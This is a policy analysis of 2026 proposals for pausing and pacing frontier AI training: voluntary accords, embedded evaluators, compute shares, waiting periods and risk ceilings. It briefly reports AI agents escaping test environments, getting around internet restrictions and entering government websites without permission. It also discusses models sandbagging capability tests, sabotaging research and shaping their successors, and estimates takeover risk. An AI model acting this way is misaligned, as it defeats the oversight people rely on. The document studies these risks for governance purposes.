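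Alaga and Schuett recommend large penalties linked to revenue, and expect a breach to damage the developer's reputation severely. They also suggest that cloud companies could refuse to supply computing power during a pause. Such a refusal would have less effect on a developer that owns its data centres, and a company that both sells cloud services and develops frontier models would have to enforce the rule against itself.

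Even developers that comply could use the time to improve their methods on smaller models and then make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Safety research that also improves capabilities can have the same effect. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting computing power and training data during a pause and capping capability gains from safety work. Enforcing these limits would require much closer supervision than checking that a large training run has stopped.

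Developers outside the scheme could keep working during a pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that fears of China catching up were overblown because pauses would be short, American export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their government. But a pause ends only when the model reaches the safety threshold, so nobody can guarantee that it will be short.

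### What developers have built since 2023

Developers have built part of the notification step. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists cyberattacks, help with developing chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous action by models among these capabilities.

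The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information and used it to improve the safety of their models. Its *Progress Update* does not give the number of warnings or mention any pauses. The agreement is voluntary. In the example, A could use it to warn B, C and D on day 50, and all four could continue training. The Forum's three stated mandates are to identify best practices, advance research and facilitate information sharing (Frontier Model Forum), and they do not include overseeing pauses.

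Each company still makes most of the decisions itself. Mengesha finds no agreed escalation path connecting the companies' internal thresholds, so they might have to discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis. Some policies are vague about the company's own response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying the conditions.

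Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. A public authority would describe possible incidents, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they would commit. They could post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. A developer might have to state, for example, that it would suspend training within two days if a competitor's model could break into protected networks.

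The registry would not require B to promise a pause. B's plan could consist of additional tests, and the authority could only point out the gap. Mengesha argues that knowing what others intend would still improve coordination, and that it is better to set up an imperfect system now than to wait for a perfect one. He also acknowledges that companies might file plans they don't intend to carry out. A bond would discourage this only if a company would lose more by forfeiting it than by carrying out the plan, so it has the same weakness as a contractual penalty.

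No mutual auditor exists yet, but some developers have proposed or begun work on a common body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*). In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

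Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively named their proposed body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. Li (2026) adds in a Chinese-language article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advance an AI safety organisation*, that the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. If it could neither test models nor order a pause, it would set common standards for several auditors, and developers would still decide whether to pause.

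The voluntary commitments that leading developers made with the White House in September 2026 also do not establish a mutual auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company chooses its own auditor, who checks whether the company has adopted internal controls. This is closer to the certification of chemical companies than to a common test of every model. Embedded evaluators, with employee-like access to a company, could see more, but they would need permission to warn its competitors and the power to make those competitors pause.

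Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. This resembled the individual pause in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but OpenAI's competitors had no agreement to stop work on similar models.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration made in November 2026, came closer to promising a joint response. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong and help develop collective responses to new threats. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it was unclear how these commitments would be enforced. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta had not signed, so at least two of the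 five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates had not promised to take part.

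## The 2026 attempt: from a call for pacing to the White House Accord

By December 2026, the five leading developers and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised President Trump to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and report to committees of their boards, but they had not promised to reduce or delay training. Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their work, and the heads of both companies wanted limits that would apply to everyone.

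### The calls before September

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company gave few details but pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It thought a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they were complying. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, described this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

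Then in July, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies appealed for international work on pacing. They could not commit their employers to anything, but their phrase caught on, and Amodei used it in the titles of two essays.

By early September, OpenAI was also considering a slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Agreement with competitors looked difficult. OpenAI was under pressure from resignations, warnings by former researchers and disclosures about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments.

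### Amodei's three steps

A day later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced Amodei that more capable agents with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study these problems in working models, and he argued that "an extra year or two" to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

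He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
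3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps differ in who has to agree, from a single company to governments that distrust each other, and they don't form a scale from voluntary to mandatory. Amodei wrote that they need not follow in strict order, and he named no trigger that would make a voluntary step mandatory.

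Embedded evaluators could still supply the measurements that a tiered scheme needs but developers keep secret. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

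Anthropic gave METR's researchers such access, letting them review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which nobody could have calculated from published information. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

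Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both commitments but writes that neither company has provided the full access it promised. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and they find close supervision expensive and inconvenient.

### Who agreed

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's call within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers train on, dissented. Washington called the idea a hoax.

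Altman went furthest, writing that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). But agreeing that someone should pace frontier development did not commit anyone to a date, a size or a share of computing power. American and United had at least named a percentage when they offered to cut flights at O'Hare.

### The White House Accord

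Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. Amodei, Musk and Huang signed in person, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. All five leading developers took part, including Google and Meta, which later stayed out of the Paris Call.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

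1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

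None of these layers limits the size, timing or speed of training. They refer to training only as a period when a company must monitor its model. A developer could double the size of its next run and start it a month early without breaking the Accord, provided its controls and audits were in place.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. This covers half of what Amodei meant by coordination among democracies but leaves out the other half, limits on the rate of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the Accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. The overlap is partial, because an auditor who assesses a company's controls does not necessarily have an employee's view of its plans.

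Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". Its signatories acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is a weak background threat because it has no trigger or deadline, and the law would contain the same controls the companies have already accepted. The threat behind the European gas target was just as mild, but it had a written trigger.

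### The dates agreed in December

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The broadcaster CNA carried the White House's list of milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
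| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors will apply are due. The board committees may hold their first review on the day the standards are due, before an auditor has had time to test anything. The dates still give outsiders something to check, since by February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met.

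They will find it harder to judge the answers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, treats the choice of auditors as a giant loophole and asks who will audit them. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter auditor requirements. But the chemical industry's experience with outside certification supports her concern.

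### The companies' own pauses

While the Accord left training alone, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their own work:

| Company and period | What it held back | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Its Mythos model | Anthropic stopped holding the model back in June |
| OpenAI, from September | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Unclear on 1 December whether it had ended |
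| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of its next model | Due to end in January 2027, or later if safety work falls short |
| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Due to end when its filters against misuse improve |

OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. It paused again in September after further failures, in which an AI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, and agents entered government websites without permission. OpenAI called the competitive disadvantage serious. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that the company had not made clear whether the pause was still in force.

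Amodei stressed that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. The company wanted to protect its model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Smaller internal research projects continued, making up for part of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

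The company decides when a voluntary pause of this kind ends. Other developers did not have to stop, and neither company had to prove to anyone else that it was ready to resume. Both pauses therefore show that a leading developer will accept some delay, but they are little help in predicting whether it would accept one that someone else controlled.

### Five principles for a law

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

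1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party with a government licence, tests the models. The authorities can block a model's release, internal use or training if it poses an unacceptable risk.
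3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors work inside every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on AI that improves AI.** A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

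The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In its full form, this process would no longer involve humans. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would also give human researchers time to study a new model before it changed their work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

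Suppose Anthropic finishes training a much better model on 1 March. Under its 14-day trial, the company could start using the model to develop more capable successors on 15 March. Under the proposed law, it would have to wait until 30 April or 30 May, and the responsible agency could extend the period. In the meantime, researchers could use the new model for safety and security work and continue capability research with the previous model.

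That last possibility weakens the speed limit considerably. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. They explain that the older AI model is only slightly worse, so research loses little speed while the newer one is off limits. The total delay exceeds one waiting period, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model.

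These figures come from simulated events that nobody has observed, so they are less precise than they look. They still show a mismatch in Amodei's plan. He hoped to gain a year or two, but on this estimate the shortest wait he proposes for the law would provide only about four months.

The pacing principle goes further because it can stop the training itself. Amodei considered two versions. A law could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could set capability thresholds that a model may not pass without adequate safeguards. He prefers thresholds and would let the agency choose them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In his first essay, he had already favoured such checkpoints over an open-ended pause.

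Until the agency sets the thresholds, nobody can say how often they would stop a training run. Alaga and Schuett also left the thresholds unspecified in 2023. One practical advantage of thresholds over a cap on computing power is that they apply to each model separately, so the agency does not have to divide a fixed total among competitors or choose a baseline year.

### What Anthropic has adopted so far

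Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its 14-day trial is a short version of the speed limit. Its postponed training run resembles the pacing principle, since the company decided its safeguards had to improve before it built a more capable model. It already publishes risk reports and lets outsiders test its models. But it cannot by itself adopt the most important part of the framework, an authority that can overrule it.

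Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if its rivals did not follow, though he hopes they will. His strategy since founding the company has been a "race to the top", in which good practices at one developer attract employees and customers, and competitors copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join.

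OpenAI recently followed another developer in promising to accept embedded evaluators. It is less certain that developers would copy one another's delays, because a company can keep training while it hosts evaluators but would lose six weeks by matching a six-week postponement. Amodei himself considers six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

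Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even an AI system that followed its instructions perfectly might be impossible to control if nobody could understand what it was doing.

Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman want the whole industry to adopt common standards, because a careful company would otherwise fall behind a careless one. The thresholds are based on capability rather than on how binding the requirements are. Requirements would become stricter as a developer's models improved,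 but the proposal does not explain who could compel the developer to meet them.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and a developer can track it throughout a training run.

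Perplexity would currently make a poor trigger for an industry-wide limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI also calculated its published results on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

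Amodei wants Congress to give an agency the power to stop training. Altman and Brockman's proposal describes no penalty and no role for government, although OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must set the rules. The two companies agree that capability thresholds should determine how fast developers may proceed, which is more than they had agreed on in September.

### Where each measure stands

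| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Appeal to the US government | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | None, but they could supply measurements for any tier |
| Limits agreed among companies in democracies | Proposal | Facilitation if companies may refuse, coordination if a common allocator decides |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | Proposal, apart from US steps towards an incident hotline with China | Binding if governments enforce them |
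| White House Accord | Signed, with dates for its controls | None, because nobody proposes changes to training plans |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Delay in progress, wait on trial | None, because each is one company's own decision |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal | Undecided |
| Amodei's speed limit and pacing principle | Proposal | Binding |

The American effort has not yet reached the facilitation tier, because no one has the job of proposing changes to the developers' training plans. The Accord's regular meetings could become a place to do this, but the companies would first have to disclose their plans to a neutral party, and they have agreed only to discuss safety standards.

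### Self-interest

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025. In October 2026, the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress gave critics new material. One of its leading lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws.

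UA.News cites a reply by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. The leaked draft weakens this argument, because Anthropic had been promoting the draft before the public could read it.

The content of Amodei's framework is a better defence. Its duties apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would bind Anthropic but not a small start-up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obey the regulations. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either.

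But leading firms can gain from a common slowdown without any exemption. If every developer has to wait 60 days, a company that is ahead keeps more of its lead than if it alone had to wait. A rival close to catching up also becomes subject to the rules as it reaches the frontier. Historic rights gave established airlines a similar advantage at Level 3 airports, although the shortage of runways there was real.

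Anthropic may also benefit from looking careful. It had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, among the risks to its business.

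### Commitments that nobody can check or enforce

Another objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its training run or can confirm when the run begins. Tech Trenches nevertheless accepts that the company probably postponed something, since a false statement to investors in the prospectus would expose it to legal action. This legal risk is some evidence that the delay is real, but not that it lasted as long as safety required.

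The 14-day wait is harder to verify. During this period, Anthropic may use a new model for safety research but not to make future models more capable, and the company itself decides which projects fall into each category. A test of whether a model follows instructions more reliably could plausibly fall into both. Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, who could examine individual projects, but they would need access to the company's research and not only its safety reports.

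Even with better information, a company that missed every date in the Accord would face embarrassment, and perhaps a less friendly administration, but no fine like the one for each extra flight at O'Hare.

Legal duties can also be weak in practice. thezvi supports Amodei's call for audited risk assessments but doubts that a law could define them well enough to stop a reluctant company from following its wording while ignoring its purpose. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to comply with California's law while treating another as the real one. He also doubts the value of mandatory testing, because the major developers already test their models. A test changes what a company does only if a bad result has consequences, so the power to block training matters more than the other measures on Amodei's list.

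### China

If only American companies slow down, Chinese developers could catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He thinks American companies are still far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, although their lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. thezvi believes the lead is larger.

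If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it would use up between a third and two thirds of the American lead on Amodei's figures. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because a slower frontier would slow them too, and larger if they can progress independently and the wait grows longer.

Amodei's main reply is to slow China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips. He supports three export bills that Congress was negotiating to include in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues explain that one of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would stop Chinese customers from ever buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

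He wants a law because existing policy lets an administration approve chip sales to China even in the middle of an American slowdown. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers. None had been shipped at that point, and Nvidia later halted deliveries of the chips it had permission to sell.

### Congress after the elections

Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, so he would probably veto a law with Amodei's speed limit. Companies can still act alone, as Altman promised in September, but Trump's opposition makes the binding tier unlikely soon, and developers who expect no law before 2029 have less reason to accept voluntary limits now.

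The midterm elections have still improved the prospects for some legislation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* attributes this to the Democrats' victories and to growing public concern about security and jobs. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

The most concrete proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan has been revising it to expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and she may proceed without him. Her revisions would put parts of Amodei's first two principles into law. However, the disclosure requirement would not impose a waiting period, so a company could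 comply by reporting that AI is helping to build its successor, without slowing down.

Trahan's version would also override only those state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The company takes a similar position in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposing any override of state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. A weak federal law that replaced stricter state rules would leave developers with fewer obligations than before.

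Congress may also lose time deciding who should write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their authority. The states face fewer obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. None of these states needs Trump's signature to regulate a developer, but a state acting alone would have to enforce any limit on training against companies that can move their computing work elsewhere.

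## Rules that could form the binding tier: pauses, compute shares and common schedules

A law that limits frontier training has to be based on something an inspector can measure, such as the size of a training run, the age of a model or the share of a company's chips used for research. None of these directly measures danger, so a company can obey the rule and still build a risky model.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, describes four rules the American government could impose: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for certain uses, a ban on using new models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group recommends starting with the pause, because it is the simplest, and choosing either the shares or the ban on new models next. The government would move from one rule to the next as its own ability to measure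 and audit improved, whether or not companies had cooperated.

### A temporary pause

During the pause, a company could use its chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. It could keep selling its existing models but could not train better ones. An auditor would only need to confirm that no chip was doing anything else, so the government could introduce the rule quickly.

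AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule under which training can resume. Companies could weaken it by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models. The companies would probably also keep buying chips, which they could switch to training when the pause ended. The pause would also stop safety experiments that need many chips, unless the law made an exception that auditors could police.

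Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, Common Dreams reports. To apply such a ban before training, a regulator would have to predict what a model will be able to do.

### Minimum shares of computing power

Under the second rule, each company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. It could also meet the safety requirement by donating computing power to outside nonprofits. At most 5% would remain for capabilities work, including training, experiments and running the AI models that help with research. This would be a steep cut for OpenAI, which used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025.

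But 5% of a very large fleet is still a lot of computing power. The following table applies the rule to Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 and shows how long each developer would need to repeat the Grok 4 training run if it used its whole 5% for that, leaving none for experiments.

| Developer | 5% share, in H100 equivalents | Days to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87,000 | 118 |
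| Google DeepMind | 79,000 | 130 |
| Anthropic | 60,000 | 172 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 50,000 | 206 |
| SpaceXAI | 31,000 | 333 |

A company that doubled its number of chips could also do twice as much capabilities work without breaking the rule, because the rule limits only the share of compute used for that work. The government could respond by adjusting the percentages. AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure progress with a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and include models that companies use only internally.

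Companies might then deliberately make their models perform badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of manipulation.

The 70% share has a different loophole. A developer could ask an outside firm to generate training data with the developer's model and then buy the data back. The computation would count as serving customers but would help train the next model. The developer could also train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would prohibit both, so auditors would have to examine where training data came from as well as how the chips were used.

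The rule would also be hardest on developers with few customers. A developer whose customers used only half of its chips would have to cut prices, find new customers or leave about a fifth of its chips idle.

### Publishing safety research

Reserving computing power for safety research normally requires someone to decide which experiments qualify. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could judge this well, because companies know much more than the regulator about their experiments and most research contributes to both safety and capabilities. The organization would require publication instead.

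Suppose a developer spends $10 million of computing power on finding a cheaper way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its competitors. But if it has to publish the results and code, its competitors can use the method too, even though it alone paid the $10 million. It therefore has little reason to spend its safety share on capabilities. Auditors mainly have to check that the developer has published its work, and outside readers can spot obvious abuse.

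Publication can also make the research less useful. A company that wants to protect its best methods may run safety experiments on older or simpler code, even though its newest systems most need study. The group would exempt details such as a model's architecture from publication and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

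In its forecasts, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of a company's computing power spent on them directly. Capabilities work would then receive the equivalent of 10%, twice what the rule appears to allow.

Publication would also help developers in other countries, who would not have to obey the American limit. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to publish less during a pause. A law could combine the two approaches only if auditors could withhold dangerous results, which would again require judging individual experiments.

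### Keeping new models out of AI research

As an alternative to the compute shares, a company could limit the models it uses for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its researchers could then start using a model that finished training on 1 March 2027 on 1 December. Amodei's proposed speed limit works the same way, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In the meantime, the company could sell the model. Customers would have it before the company's researchers could use it to build a successor, which would give society more time to respond. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve its own aims.

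AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the compute shares at first and slower progress later, when AI does more of the research. It considers the later period more important, because models will be more dangerous by then but also more useful for safety research. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

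Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises Anthropic's own 14-day wait as far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total only 84 days, even if research stopped completely each time.

The nine-month rule does not limit the size or number of training runs. It also needs a definition of when training ends, since developers often keep adjusting a model after the main run. Without that definition, a company could substantially improve an old model and still treat it as old.

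Auditors would also have to decide which activities count as AI research. Using a model to repair a company's billing system probably does not count, but using one to speed up the software for running experiments might. Exceptions for safety research would bring back the problem that publication was meant to avoid. AI Futures Project suggests either allowing no exceptions, if they prove too easy to exploit, or permitting safety research only within a published share of computing power.

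### A ceiling on risk

The fourth rule would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

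If each of *n* companies has a monthly risk *r*, and the risks are independent and constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* months is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ

With three companies at 1% a month, 17 months give 51 company-months, and P = 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%.

This matches the illustration in AI Futures Project's proposal. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75%, and supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The corresponding average it gives is roughly 1% per company per month.

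The figures fit a period of about 17 months, but the rule should make the transition last longer than it would at full speed. If it took 30 months, three companies at 1% would reach about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the monthly average would have to fall below 0.6%. The total also rises with the number of companies, and five at 1% would reach 57% in 17 months. To fix the total, a government would have to divide it among the companies, and could face disputes over shares like those at O'Hare.

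The group acknowledges that 1% is an enormously high limit. The FAA, by comparison, allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Even so, AI companies might struggle to stay below 1% because capabilities could change very quickly.

A risk ceiling has the advantage of rewarding any measure that makes AI safer. A company could use a less efficient but safer method, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw a model that tried to influence its successor. Under compute shares, none of these would earn it more computing power for capabilities work.

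AI takeover risk is much harder to measure than aviation risk, though, because aviation has long records of accidents and nobody has observed an AI takeover. Assessors would have to agree on whether to count a takeover only after mass deaths or at an earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre. METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a hostile government could favour assessors who gave high figures to companies it disliked. Either bias would be hard to prove.

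### One timetable for every developer

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a blog post, proposes that all frontier developers follow the same yearly calendar:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 1 January | Developers register their plans, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them stop the run |
| 1 January | The regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and registered runs can start |
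| 30 June | Models submitted by this date count as submitted at the same time |
| July to December | The regulator tests the models |
| 31 December | Developers may sell the models that have passed |
| The following year | Safety researchers study the approved models and develop tests for larger ones |

The regulator does not raise the maximum until a model passes. Rules for older sizes eventually lapse, so developers can train models two or three generations behind the frontier without supervision.

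This design is the closest to an airport season, since the dates are fixed in advance and all developers apply together. But the regulator limits the size of each run rather than the total amount of training, so it needs no baseline. Each developer decides whether a run of the permitted size is worth the money.

The timetable makes simultaneous runs likely, because companies will want to start as soon as the maximum rises. The post's proposal allows this, but is meant to remove the reward for finishing first. Suppose developer A submits a model on 1 March and developer B submits one on 20 June. Both can start selling on 31 December, so A gains nothing by skipping safety checks to save three months. A model submitted on 1 July would be late, and the regulator tests late models in order of submission, so companies in danger of missing the deadline would still rush.

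The maximum could instead rise a little every week, with a fixed interval between the start of each run and its approval. This would spread out the regulator's work and avoid a single deadline. But competitors' models would reach the market at different times, and a company might start a run before it was ready, just to get an earlier approval date.

The main penalty is exclusion from the American market. Pharmaceutical companies often abandon a drug that American regulators would not approve, even if another country might, because that market is so profitable. The post predicts that AI developers would do the same, since frontier runs are too expensive to undertake without American customers. Its proposal would place few restrictions on approved models, to make the market more attractive. The post also suggests using export controls on chips as leverage over countries that do not cooperate.

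Denying market access is a weak sanction against a company that gains more from using a model internally than from selling it. Such a company could use an unapproved model for AI research and sell only the smaller models that resulted. The timetable would also need a rule on internal use, such as the nine-month wait.

The post admits other gaps, since developers may make a model much more capable after training or find methods that need less computing power. According to the post, regulators could measure the size of a run but probably could not recognise an important new algorithm. The post also assumes that China does not want to spend heavily on overtaking the United States if American developers hold back.

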